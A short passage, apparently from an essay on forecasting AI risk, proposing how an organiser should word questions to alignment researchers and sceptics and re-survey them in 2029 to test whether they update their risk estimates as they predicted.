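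For both questions, the organiser should ask for all the numbers directly and name a judge whom both sides accept. FRI's question about a theoretical solution to alignment let the concerned group choose the experts who would decide the answer, and a "yes" wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's estimate. The organiser should then put the same questions to the same people in 2029, including those who have left the field. Suppose a respondent said in 2027 that good news on oversight would lower their estimate to 10%, but is still at 30% after getting it. They have either found a new reason to worry or were wrong about what would change their mind.
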